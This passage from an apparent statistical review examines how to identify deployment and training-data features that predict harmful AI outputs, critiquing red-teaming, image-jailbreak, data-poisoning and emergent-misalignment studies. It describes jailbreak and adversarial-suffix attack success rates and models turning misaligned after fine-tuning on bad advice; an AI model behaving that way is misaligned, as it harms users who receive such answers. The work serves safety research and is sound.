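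Carlson limits a different error rate, the probability of making k or more false discoveries. With k = 3 and a 5% limit, the chance of three or more false entries would be at most 5%, however long the list is. The method estimates the dependence between features from the data instead of assuming its form, and Carlson proved that it works in large samples even with far more features than observations. The theory assumes independent observations, but a developer could try using one summary per family. In Carlson's main examples, each test concerns one feature without adjusting for the others, so a close copy of a relevant feature would count as a genuine discovery.

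| Method | Main assumption about the features or tests | What must be independent | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Valid p-values, independent or positively dependent | Depends on how the analyst gets the p-values | Any sample size, if the p-values are exact |
| Model-X knockoffs | Known joint distribution of the features | Rows | Any sample size |
| Data splitting with mirror statistics | Symmetric, weakly dependent statistics for irrelevant features | The two parts of the data | Large samples |
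| Wen and colleagues | An accurate enough prediction model | Rows | Large samples |
| Carlson | No particular form of dependence | Rows | Large samples |

For a developer with 200 prompt families and perhaps five or ten relevant features, Benjamini–Hochberg with p-values that account for the families looks like the best starting point. It can return a short list, and moderate dependence between tests seems to do much less damage than treating rows from the same family as independent.

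## Deployment features: what mixed-model studies have found

Most published studies that relate deployment features to harmful outputs start with a handful of features the researchers chose in advance. These studies often include tens of thousands of responses, but some features vary across only a few templates or models.

### Red-teaming instructions

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to get harmful outputs from an AI system to find its weaknesses. Feffer and colleagues studied whether red-teamers' instructions affect how much harm they find. They took five instruction templates from real exercises by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each template for three domains of harm (autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions.

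The same model wrote 100 attack prompts from each set, and the researchers used them against five target models. Some responses failed for technical reasons, and 20,812 remained. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged about 17% of these harmful.

The mixed model had fixed effects for four properties of the instructions and random intercepts for the template, domain and target model. The likelihood-ratio statistic in the table is twice the gain in log-likelihood from including the property.

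| Property of the instructions | Harmful responses | Likelihood-ratio statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% | 150.89 | < 0.001 |
| Detail about the harm | low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% | 26.36 | < 0.001 |
| Examples | with 21.7%, without 14.4% | 11.31 | < 0.001 |
| Definitions of harm | with 15.1%, without 18.7% | 4.14 | 0.042 |

Examples make the largest difference to the raw rates but have only the third-largest statistic. When the analysis leaves out examples, the template's random effect can absorb much of that difference.

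The estimated random-effect variances were 0.074 for the target model, 0.046 for the domain and 0.021 for the template. The four properties explained 6.2% of the variation on the log-odds scale (marginal R² = 0.062), and adding the random effects raised this to 10.1%. The properties therefore do little to predict whether a particular response will be harmful, but they could still matter for the average rate. The marginal R² implies that their combined effect has a standard deviation of about 0.48 on the log-odds scale, so instructions one standard deviation above average in that effect would raise a 17% rate of harm to about 25%.

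### How much five templates can show

Of the five templates, Anthropic's has only examples, Meta's has only definitions, the UK's has both, and the other two have neither. Feffer and colleagues warn that the effects of examples and definitions may partly reflect other differences between the templates. Gray Swan's template, for example, is for cybersecurity professionals testing computer systems, while Meta's is for crowdworkers chatting with a bot. Feffer and colleagues add that definitions might even increase attack success if the templates were otherwise alike.

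Even without such differences, the reported p-values for these two properties are too small. The rough recalculation below is not in the paper. Because examples and definitions vary only between templates, the analysis effectively has five data points for them. Estimating a baseline and two effects uses three, leaving two degrees of freedom to estimate how much templates vary for other reasons. The 95% interval for that variance runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate.

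The test statistics should therefore be compared with a t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails than the normal distribution. Feffer and colleagues report a z of 2.679 for definitions, and using the t distribution raises the p-value from 0.0074 to about 0.12. For examples, the z is 6.788 in absolute value, and the p-value rises from less than 0.0001 to about 0.02. Using the square roots of the likelihood-ratio statistics instead gives p-values of about 0.18 for definitions and 0.08 for examples. The evidence that definitions matter is weak, and the evidence that examples matter is moderate at best.

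Two of the five templates have examples, and there are ten ways to choose two templates from five. Even if examples had no effect, the two templates that have them would produce the two highest rates of harm by chance one time in ten.

Feffer and colleagues ran two replications with a more advanced model, but both reused the same five templates. One added this model as a sixth target for the original attack prompts. Across all six targets, the results for the four properties barely changed. For the new target alone, length was no longer significant (p = 0.328), although it had been by far the strongest predictor. Adding the new target also raised the estimated variance between target models from 0.074 to 3.035, so the original five were a poor basis for estimating how much models differ.

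In the other replication, the advanced model rewrote the templates and generated new attacks. The variance between templates rose to 0.207, ten times the original estimate. With the random effect for templates included, neither examples (p = 0.083) nor definitions (p = 0.182) was significant. Feffer and colleagues then removed that random effect because it was collinear with the two properties, and both p-values fell below 0.001.

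Removing the random effect for templates does not solve the problem. The collinearity correctly reflects how little information five templates provide about two properties that never vary within a template. Without the random effect, the analysis ignores the design effect for templates. The likelihood-ratio statistic for examples rose from 3.01 to 168.64 on the same data.

The result for detail about the harm has a similar weakness. Feffer and colleagues assigned the level of detail experimentally, but they used only one subdomain of harm in each domain. In the autonomy domain, for example, the medium and high levels were both about copyright. More detail lowered the rate of harm in the autonomy and physical domains, while in the psychological domain the rate fell and then rose above its starting point. A rough analysis of variance on the nine published averages, again not from the paper,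 gives a p-value of about 0.6 for the average effect of detail if the three domains are treated as a sample from a wider population. Detail probably mattered in these tests, but they provide almost no evidence about its effect on harm in general.

The obvious remedy is to use more templates, which could come from Feffer and colleagues' review of 228 earlier exercises and methods. Adding examples to some copies of a template but not others would be better still, because the comparison would then be between copies of the same template.

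### Properties that change together

*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) tested how images affect whether models comply with harmful requests, using 313 requests and five main models. The properties studied included the number of tiles in an image, its entropy (a measure of how varied its pixels are) and its similarity in meaning to the request. These were harder to separate than the properties in the red-teaming study, where different properties appeared in different sets of templates.

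They fitted logistic mixed models with a random intercept for each request. When they entered the three properties as continuous predictors, the condition number, which measures how close some combination of the predictors comes to being redundant, was 451–471. The ideal is 1, and analysts usually start to worry at around 30. The number was high because each property had a single average value in each experimental condition, and there were only a few conditions. Estimating the effects of three properties and an intercept requires at least four distinct conditions, however many responses each condition has.

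Chen and colleagues therefore relied mainly on paired comparisons, changing only the image and keeping the request the same. They attributed a difference to a property only if no other measured property changed with it. Five of the 13 main tests remained significant under both the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and the Holm correction. The Holm correction controls the family-wise error rate and has slightly more power than Bonferroni.

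Chen and colleagues could attribute only one of those five results to a single measured property. On Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing pictures related to the request with pictures generated for other requests lowered the rate of harmful compliance by 11.9 percentage points. The other four models showed no significant effect. Chen and colleagues adopted their attribution rule after collecting the data and say the result needs a replication planned in advance.

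Chen and colleagues also reported a feature that predicted harm because it coincided with another feature. On Gemma-3-4B, the rate of harmful compliance was 2.9% for images with one tile, 6.1% with four and 45.7% with twelve, but only the twelve-tile images contained the harmful text. When they kept the text visible and varied the number of distinct pictures around it, the rate stayed at about 46%. If a developer had measured the number of tiles but not the visibility of the text, any of the selection methods in the earlier sections could have selected the number of tiles.

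Unmeasured properties can also have larger effects than measured ones. Two versions of one type of image, which differed in padding and borders, had rates 19 points apart on Gemma-3-4B, compared with the 11.9 points for relevance on Qwen. Chen and colleagues had not set out to study padding.

### Effects that differ between models

In Van Doren and Ford's study, the average effect of text-only attacks was very uncertain because the effect differed so much between the four models. The same problem can appear with more models. *ASCII Attack* (2026) compared one way of presenting harmful requests with a matched control, using 43,113 responses from eleven models. Treating the models as fixed gave a coefficient of 0.99 with a standard error of 0.025. Adding random slopes for models and topics hardly changed the coefficient, which was 1.02, but raised the standard error to 0.47, nearly 19 times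 as large. The 95% confidence interval was 0.11 to 1.93.

The effect's standard deviation across models was 1.19. If the effects are normally distributed, this presentation would make about one model in five less likely to give an unsafe answer.

Garg and colleagues had a similar problem with languages. Their analysis accounted for the correlation of 0.45 between responses to the same harmful prompt. But a language had opposite effects in different models, and the pooled odds ratios averaged over these differences, so they also tested the languages separately in each model.

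*Lumen-bench* (2026) covers more models. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to 174,928 observations of models that can call software tools, with a fixed coefficient for each of 27 models and standard errors that account for repeated observations of the same model. The odds of harmful behaviour were 11.5 times as high with a neutral prompt as with an "ethical" one (interval 6.5 to 20.1). This odds ratio applies only to models that behaved harmfully at least once, because the regression excluded three others that never did and whose coefficients would have been infinite.

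*Lumen-bench* bases its main conclusions about language on one paired difference per model, rather than on this regression, and corrects for the four comparisons within each type of prompt. The sample size for these conclusions is therefore the number of models.

### From four properties to hundreds

With one number per model, statistical significance becomes harder to reach as the list of features grows. *ASCII Attack* used an exact one-sided signed-rank test on the eleven models for four comparisons. The smallest p-value this test can give is 1/2¹¹, or about 0.0005, when all eleven models change in the predicted direction. That is small enough for four tests. With 500 features, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0001, and no feature could pass with fewer than 14 models, however large its effect.

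Features that are constant within a group are even more limited. Suppose a developer measured 100 yes-or-no properties of Feffer and colleagues' five templates, each present in some templates and absent from others. There are only 15 ways to divide five templates into two groups, so the 100 properties would produce at most 15 patterns. Properties with the same pattern would be identical or exact opposites, and no statistical method could show which of them mattered. A regression could estimate separate effects for at most four properties.

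With more groups, exact copies become less common, but chance associations remain a problem. Suppose a developer has 500 irrelevant features that are constant within groups and compares each one with the groups' unexplained tendencies to produce harm. The strongest correlation would typically be about 0.65 with 20 groups and about 0.22 with 200.

The same limit applies to features of judges. Ford and colleagues included annotators' age group and gender as fixed effects, but 29 annotators are too few to estimate the effects of more than a very few such features.

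### Why usage logs are harder than experiments

In an experiment, researchers can make features vary independently. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested every combination of five kinds of user vulnerability, six user intentions and nine chatbots, so vulnerability was unrelated to the choice of chatbot. The researchers could therefore estimate how the effect of vulnerability varied between chatbots, and they found significant differences.

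Users of a real product choose their own settings. Suppose 10% of users are determined to get something harmful and succeed in 5% of their requests, while harm occurs in 0.5% of other users' requests. Suppose also that determined users switch on web search 60% of the time, other users switch it on 20% of the time, and search has no effect on harm. The rate of harm would still be about 1.6% with search and 0.7% without it. In a large log, this difference would be highly significant.

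If the log identifies users, the developer can compare responses within each user, as with prompt families. But only users who use both settings contribute to the comparison, and when harm is rare, few of them would have a harmful response under one setting and a harmless one under the other.

Settings can also change together over time. A product update might introduce a new model, a new system prompt and a new filter on the same day. If every update does this, analysts cannot use the log to separate their effects, just as Chen and colleagues could not separate properties that changed together. Users may also change at the same time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude in which the assistant could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. In feedback data from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate or severe cases became more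 common, particularly after May 2025. The increase coincided with the release of two new models, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to them, partly because the mix of users giving feedback may have changed.

Some features in a log may be consequences of harm. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, found that expressions of romantic interest and claims that the chatbot was sentient were much more common in longer conversations. They say these topics could promote heavy use or result from it. A developer looking for predictors of a harmful response should use only features that were fixed before the response, such as the number of earlier messages rather than the conversation's total length.

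### What studies of real usage have found so far

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They also rated conditions that might make such problems more likely, including user vulnerability, which was severe in about one conversation in 300. The potential for harm was generally greater when these conditions were more severe. With so many conversations, chance is a minor concern for common features. The main doubts are about who chose to have these conversations and how the automated ratings were made.

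Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 users. Every user or their family had reported psychological harm, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. The data can therefore show which behaviours occur together in harmful cases, but not which behaviours distinguish those cases from harmless ones. The small number of users also limits the evidence. If messages from the same user had a correlation of 0.1, the full dataset would provide no more information about a feature that is constant for each user than 190 independent messages would.

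A language model labelled the messages with 28 codes, such as whether the chatbot claimed to be sentient. The codes form 378 pairs, so testing each at the 5% level would produce about 19 associations by chance, even if the tests correctly accounted for the grouping of messages by the 19 users. Moore and colleagues say their labelling was meant to be descriptive, and their results are best used to suggest features for other studies to test.

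*Safety Nudges* (2026) covers more ordinary chatbot use. A browser extension checked 6,674 responses to 45 people over two weeks, and an auditing model flagged 2,908 of them, about 44%. That is hundreds of times the rate of severe problems in Sharma and colleagues' data, so the two studies set very different thresholds for a problem, and a feature that predicts one kind of flag may not predict the other. The researchers reduced the flags to 2,059 separate warning episodes, so an analysis that counted every flag as independent would overstate the evidence.

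*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) used logistic mixed models to analyze labels such as whether a response acknowledged the risk. Most of the variation was between participants rather than between the statements tested, although the researchers warn that particular combinations of participant and statement could explain part of this. For two of the five labels, nearly every response fell into the same category, so the models could not give stable estimates. The same problem can occur when harm is rare.

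None of these usage studies searched through hundreds of features with a stated limit on false discoveries. A developer doing this would need to keep all of a user's conversations in the same part of the data split, and likewise all conversations that share a template. If different users share templates, meeting both conditions may require discarding some conversations. Testing the selected features on data from a later period would also show whether they still predict harm after the product and its users have changed.

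## Training-data features: training runs, examples and influence scores

A developer may want to know whether some property of the training data, such as the share of forum text, makes models more harmful. Even a fine-tuning set of a million examples produces only one model, with one value for the share of forum text. Collecting 100,000 responses from that model would measure its rate of harm precisely, but would not show how the rate changes with the share of forum text. The unit of observation for a general claim about which training data make models harmful is therefore the training run, and the data have to differ between runs.

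The rough conditions from earlier sections can be used to estimate how many training runs a search would need. With five relevant features among 500 candidates, the number of runs should be well above 5 × log 500, which is about 31. The screening theorem of Schelldorfer and colleagues depends on the square of the number of relevant features, and 5² × log 500 is about 155, even without the theorem's extra logarithms. The debiased lasso has a stricter condition, based on (5 × log 500)², which is about 966. Few developers have that many finished models, and those they have often differ in many ways at once.

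### Training on many random subsets

One solution is to create the variation deliberately. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 labelled training images. They fitted a lasso for each test image, with 50,000 candidate features that each recorded whether a run had included a particular training image. The outcome was the classifier's margin, which is its score for the correct label minus its highest score for a wrong one. They preferred the margin to a right-or-wrong label because it keeps information about the classifier's confidence and suits a least-squares regression. A harm score would have the same advantages over a harmful-or-not label.

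Each row of this regression is a training run on a random subset of the images. Unmeasured differences between runs can therefore produce an association between an image and the outcome only by chance. Each coefficient estimates the effect of including an image, averaged over random subsets.

The predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins, averaged over 100 classifiers trained on the same subset. When Ilyas and colleagues removed chosen sets of images and retrained, the predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.98. A lasso on 10,000 runs predicted new runs better than a regression without the penalty on all 300,000, even though 10,000 is far fewer than the number of candidates.

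The 300,000 training runs were feasible only because the classifiers were tiny. Each took 17 seconds to train on one A100 graphics processor, and a machine with eight of them could train 40,000 a day, so the runs needed about a week. Including runs with other subset sizes and a second dataset, Ilyas and colleagues trained about four million models. If each fine-tuning run of a language model took one hour on one processor, 300,000 runs would take 34 processor-years.

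### Fewer runs, with knockoffs

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, used a similar design with far fewer runs. They planted a few poisoned sources in the training data to teach the model a particular mistake, then checked whether a lasso with knockoffs could find those sources. A source could be a single image, a user or a web address. The numbers of runs in the table come from their formula, c × k × log₂N, where k is the number of poisoned sources, N is the number of all sources and c is between 8 and 48.

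| Candidate sources | Poisoned | Training runs | Precision | Share of poisoned sources found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,960 images | 10 | about 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
| 50,000 images | 50 | about 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| 5,025 web addresses | 5 | about 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| 1,000 users | 11 | about 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

For the developer's five relevant features among 500, the same formula gives about 360 to 2,150 runs. This range is more realistic than 31, but poison is unusually easy to detect, and subtler effects could require more runs. For the last two rows of the table, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the fully trained model on each subset, which took less compute.

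Knockoffs work much better here than they did on Enkhbayar's autoencoder features, because Lin and colleagues set each source's probability of inclusion themselves and so knew the exact joint distribution of the features. A source's knockoff is a second coin flip with the same probability, and its result has no effect on the training data.

Lin and colleagues' guarantee is weaker than it looks for short lists. To avoid the minimum list length that knockoff+ imposes, they controlled a relaxed error rate, which divides the number of false selections by the total number of selections plus 1/q, where q is the target. At a 10% target, a method that always returned a single false source would have a relaxed error rate of 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%, and would meet the target even though every selection was false. The high precision in the table is better evidence than the guarantee, but it was calculated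 only for non-empty lists.

The experiments also show why removing one example at a time can miss a cause. With 50 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, randomly removing up to half of the training data did not affect the planted mistake, because enough poisoned images remained. Removing any single image from the full dataset therefore had almost no effect. Lin and colleagues instead averaged each source's effect over subsets of many sizes, including small ones that lacked most of the other poisoned images.

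Grouping the data can reduce the number of training runs needed. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues divided 300,000 users into 300 groups by time, searched for the poisoned groups, and then searched for users within them. This two-stage search found 60% of the poisoned users with close to 100% precision in 1,500 runs, before a direct search over all users had found any. A developer could start with whole data sources and then examine only those that affect the harmful output.

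### Influence scores from a single model

Later work has sought similar answers without thousands of training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) predicts how one specific model would have behaved with different training data, whereas datamodels predict the average behaviour of many models trained the same way. The method differentiates through the whole training process to calculate a metagradient, the rate at which an outcome would change if each training example had slightly more or less weight. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), calculating one metagradient takes about as much computation as training itself, and the result can be used to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a language model, the predicted and actual test losses had a correlation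 of 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

Influence functions are an older and rougher approximation, which needs only the finished model. If φ measures harm, the influence of training example z is

influence(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where ∇ℓ(z) lists how the example's training loss changes with each of the model's weights, ∇φ does the same for harm, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. At the end of training, that loss should be at a minimum, where its gradient is zero. Giving example z a small extra weight ε adds ε∇ℓ(z) to the gradient, and the model's weights have to move by −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(z) to bring it back to zero. Multiplying this movement by ∇φ gives the change in harm.

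Language models do not satisfy the usual assumptions of this derivation, and H is far too large to calculate exactly. Researchers approximate H, often with a method called EK-FAC, or leave it out and measure how similar the two gradients are. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) derive influence functions without assuming a convex loss, which gives a better theoretical reason to use them. Because training on the same data can produce different models, they study how the whole distribution of outputs depends on the data.

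Once every example has an influence score, the developer can regress the scores on measured features, such as topic, length or whether the example contains code. This regression may have a million rows, but each score only approximates the example's effect in one training run.

We therefore need to know how much the scores would change in another run. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) reports that they were very sensitive to the random starting weights, the order of the data and the batch size. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) reports that noise from such sources often dominates the scores. *f-INE* (2025) notes that data with little influence in one run may matter in the next, and proposes a hypothesis test that accounts for this randomness.

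Averages over many examples may be more stable. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared the contributions of whole domains of text at two model sizes, with three runs at each. The broad patterns were similar across runs and seemed somewhat more sensitive to data order than to starting weights. This is encouraging for developers whose candidate features are domains, but three runs are too few to estimate the remaining variation well.

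### Which bad advice causes emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. It suits tests of influence scores because the fine-tuning sets are small enough for researchers to remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain, and see whether the behaviour changes.

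Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used three datasets of 6,000 examples each, with bad advice about cars, careers or education. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples from one dataset, then collected ten answers to each of 44 questions, most unrelated to the dataset. Qwen 3 32B scored the answers from 0 to 9, and a score below 3 counted as misaligned. They retrained the model 12 times for each way of filtering the data, combining four sets of starting weights with three data orders. The table shows the results for career advice. WildGuard is a classifier that rates how harmful a text is.

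| The 20% of examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | barely changed |
| Highest influence | about 40% |
| Lowest influence | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

With 440 answers per run and 12 runs, the difference between two rows has a standard error of about one percentage point from the random sampling of answers. Variation between runs would increase that error, but the gap of almost 15 points between removing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring examples is unlikely to be noise. The scores also ranked examples throughout the dataset. Compared with training on a random tenth, training on only the top tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points, and training on only the bottom tenth lowered it by about 20 points.

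The filter was a weak remedy. Removing a fifth of the data left about 40% of answers misaligned, because the remaining examples were also bad advice. Part of the difference between high- and low-influence examples may also be how well they teach the narrow task. Training on the 20% of examples with the lowest influence reduced bad answers within the narrow domain from about 95% to slightly below 80%.

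The score that best detects bad examples may not be the best one for choosing which examples to remove. In a dataset with equal amounts of good and bad advice, WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for influence scores. But removing the fifth of the examples with the highest influence scores left the model slightly less misaligned than removing the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful.

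Paulo and colleagues repeated the analysis with ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families. Scores from different runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from different models mostly had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some correlations were negative for careers and education. Noise can't fully explain the lower correlations between models. If runs of the same model have a correlation of 0.8, a correlation of 0.45 between two models rises only to about 0.45 / 0.8, or 0.56, after correcting for noise. This is consistent with the retraining results, in which scores from other models were generally less effective than OLMo's own at changing OLMo's behaviour.

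Of these experiments, Paulo and colleagues' attempt to explain the influence scores is the closest to a search for training-data features. A language model rated the examples on five properties: wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, the user's vulnerability and overconfidence. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence. An example's length and training loss predicted its influence poorly. The researchers report finding no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential. A larger set of candidate features and a lasso might do better, but the disagreement between models suggests that many of the selected features would apply to only some models.

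### Scoring concepts instead of answers

An influence score for one harmful answer can reflect incidental details of that answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tried to avoid this by measuring influence on a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as "evil". They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to maths problems. Half of each dataset was benign.

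In every setting, removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the trait, and ranking by influence on the concept worked better than ranking by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could make a model much more "evil" than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, the "evil" score rose from about 1 to about 10 out of 100. Some of this increase is expected, because a good ranking would leave out the benign half of the dataset. Comparing the top examples with a random selection of harmful ones would show how much the ranking adds.

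Kowal and colleagues also tested a shortcut that measures how strongly each example activates the concept. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the shortcut and 1,161 seconds with influence functions, not counting the time influence functions need to calculate H. The shortcut sometimes failed completely on the maths dataset, whose content has little to do with evil. It did well on OASST1, a real dataset of conversations with assistants. Training on all the English data in OASST1 raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the shortcut rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8.

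To find out what influential examples have in common, Kowal and colleagues grouped them with a sparse autoencoder and ranked its features by total influence. For an answer about violent revenge, ordinary influence functions gave features such as "tax relief", while concept influence gave historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality. These are easier to interpret, but ranking by total influence favours features that are active in many examples, and counts the same examples more than once when features overlap. It does not test whether a feature predicts influence once the others are known. Removing whole groups of examples by feature changed the trait after retraining, so the groups contained relevant data, but the top 20% of features covered 70% of the training examples.

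### Filtering a full fine-tuning dataset

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) scored training examples by how similar their gradients were to those of harmful answers. The first test used 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code, with models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. An insecure example scored higher than a secure one 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model. If the 12,000 examples were independent, the standard error of the Qwen figure would be about 0.5 percentage points, so it is clearly above 50%. But each family had only one fine-tuned model, so we can't tell whether the gap between Qwen and Mistral would appear in other runs.

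Reddy and colleagues then applied the method to Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. Scoring them all with the small model Qwen 3 0.6B took about an hour on eight H100 processors. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of known unsafe responses, and fine-tuned three other models on the rest. The table gives the success rate of an attack that adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request, averaged over three runs.

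| Model | All data | 20% removed by a language-model judge | 20% removed by gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Gradient similarity also did better than removing 20% at random, so the smaller dataset does not explain the improvement. Scores from one small model therefore helped three others, whereas Paulo and colleagues found that scores transferred imperfectly. The two results are compatible because Reddy and colleagues did not test whether each model's own scores would have worked better. Separating ordinary data from risky data may also be easier than ranking examples that are all bad advice.

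The removed examples included more maths problems with failed Python code, more arithmetic told as a story and more simple coding tasks. Reddy and colleagues rightly call these patterns "suggestive rather than established", because they looked for them after seeing which examples the method had removed and did not control false discoveries. The patterns also reflect similarity to unsafe responses in the small Qwen model's gradients, and an example could share that similarity without making any model less safe. Retraining without the whole 20% tests the filter as a whole, so any one of these patterns could be irrelevant.

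### A ranking without error control

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, went further in linking individual training examples to features. They fitted a regression that uses 75 autoencoder features to predict how likely Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is to refuse a prompt. For each of 200 training examples, they simulated one training step and calculated how much it would change each of the 75 coefficients, which gave 15,000 changes. To find the features that each example affects most unusually, they converted each change to a z-score, the number of standard deviations between that change and the average change in the same coefficient across the 200 examples.

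The paper's main example is a request for a story about murdering a warthog, paired with a refusal. The feature for violent scenes had the highest z-score, 2.88, and two others were above 1.96. If the z-scores were normally distributed and this example were ordinary, we would expect 75 × 0.05 = 3.75 features to be more than 1.96 from zero by chance. If the 75 features were also independent, the chance that at least one would be 2.88 or more from zero would be about one in four. The top feature fits a violent story, which is some evidence in its favour, but the z-scores alone do not show that this example is unusual.

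These z-scores also divide by the spread between training examples, whereas a test statistic would divide by the uncertainty in each change. About 5% of 15,000 normally distributed z-scores would therefore exceed 1.96 in absolute value, however precisely Habibi and colleagues had measured the changes. Applying Benjamini–Hochberg to these z-scores would not show whether a change would recur. To test that, the researchers would need to know how much each change varies between training runs or samples of evaluation prompts.

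The signs can also be misleading. Habibi and colleagues say that the warthog example pushes a copyright feature towards compliance, and they present this as interference between unrelated behaviours. The change is −0.126, but its z-score is +1.88, which by their description of the z-score means that the average example pushes this feature further towards compliance than the warthog example does.

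Habibi and colleagues tested the method by retraining without examples that seemed to affect the wrong features. Removing the examples a human reviewer had confirmed raised accuracy on 200 prompts from 79.5% to 84.0%, a difference of nine prompts. Removing those selected by an automatic rule raised it by one prompt. The original model, before fine-tuning, scored 85.0%. They used one run per condition and did not compare the results with random removal. They say that repeated runs and a random-removal comparison are both necessary before crediting their selection method.

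### A random effect for the training run

With outcomes from many runs, the developer could fit

log-odds of harm = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₅₀₀x₅₀₀ + u(run) + b(prompt family)

where the x's are properties of a run's training data. The random effect u covers everything else that makes one run more harmful than another, including its starting weights, its data order and any data properties nobody measured. Without u, the standard errors would be too small, as they are when the developer ignores prompt families.

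The developer cannot estimate u's variance from a single run. The x's and u are constant within a run, so an opposite change in u can cancel any change in β₁ without affecting the fit. Repeating the run on the same data with new random seeds would show how much u varies with the seed, but the x's would still be constant. The developer therefore needs both repeated runs and runs with different data. Paulo and colleagues' 12 runs per filter help measure variation between seeds, but each set of 12 uses the same dataset and so counts as only one data composition.

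Suppose u has a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log-odds scale, and the developer compares two datasets with one run each. Even with unlimited responses, the standard error of the difference would be 0.3 × √2, or 0.42. A 95% interval would extend from 0.44 to 2.3 times the estimated odds ratio. With 12 runs per dataset, it would extend from 0.79 to 1.27 times the estimate.

Regressions on influence scores need a random slope instead, because a feature's relationship to influence can differ between runs. If its slope has a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, a regression on 939,343 independent examples from one run could estimate that run's slope with a standard error of about 0.001. But the standard error would be at least 0.1 if the same estimate were used for the average slope across runs. Slopes would also vary between base models, probably by more than they vary between runs, because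 different base models' scores agree poorly.

Randomising whole data sources looks like the most practical design for a developer who can do many small fine-tuning runs. If each of 20 sources is included in a run with probability one half, every run provides evidence about all 20. If u again has a standard deviation of 0.3 and each run yields many responses, 100 runs would give each source's effect a standard error of about 0.07. After a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, the developer would have about an 80% chance of detecting a source that multiplies the odds of harm by 1.3. The result would apply to the base model used in those runs.

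## From a selected feature to a cause

Suppose 20% of the requests in a developer's log are repeat requests, made by people whose first attempt the model refused. The log doesn't link conversations, so it doesn't show which requests these are. Half of the repeat requests contain the phrase "for research purposes", compared with 10% of other requests. The model responds harmfully to 5% of repeat requests and 1% of the others, whether or not they contain the phrase.

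Responses would be harmful for 3.2% of prompts with the phrase and 1.5% of other prompts, because repeat requests make up 56% of the first group and 12% of the second. In 100,000 independent responses, the coefficient for the phrase would be about 15 standard errors from zero. The phrase would pass a Bonferroni correction, stability selection and a test on held-out data. A random effect for the prompt family wouldn't remove the association if repeat requests were equally common in every family. Selecting the phrase would not be an error, because it does predict harm given everything in the log. But deleting it from every prompt would leave the overall rate of harm at 1.8%.

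### Why the lasso can keep a proxy and drop the cause

Measuring the cause poorly may not solve the problem. Suppose that users' determination raises the harm score by 0.30 per standard deviation. A language model rates determination from the text, and its ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with actual determination. The log also records the number of earlier messages, which has no effect on harm but has a correlation of 0.8 with determination. The errors in the two measurements are unrelated.

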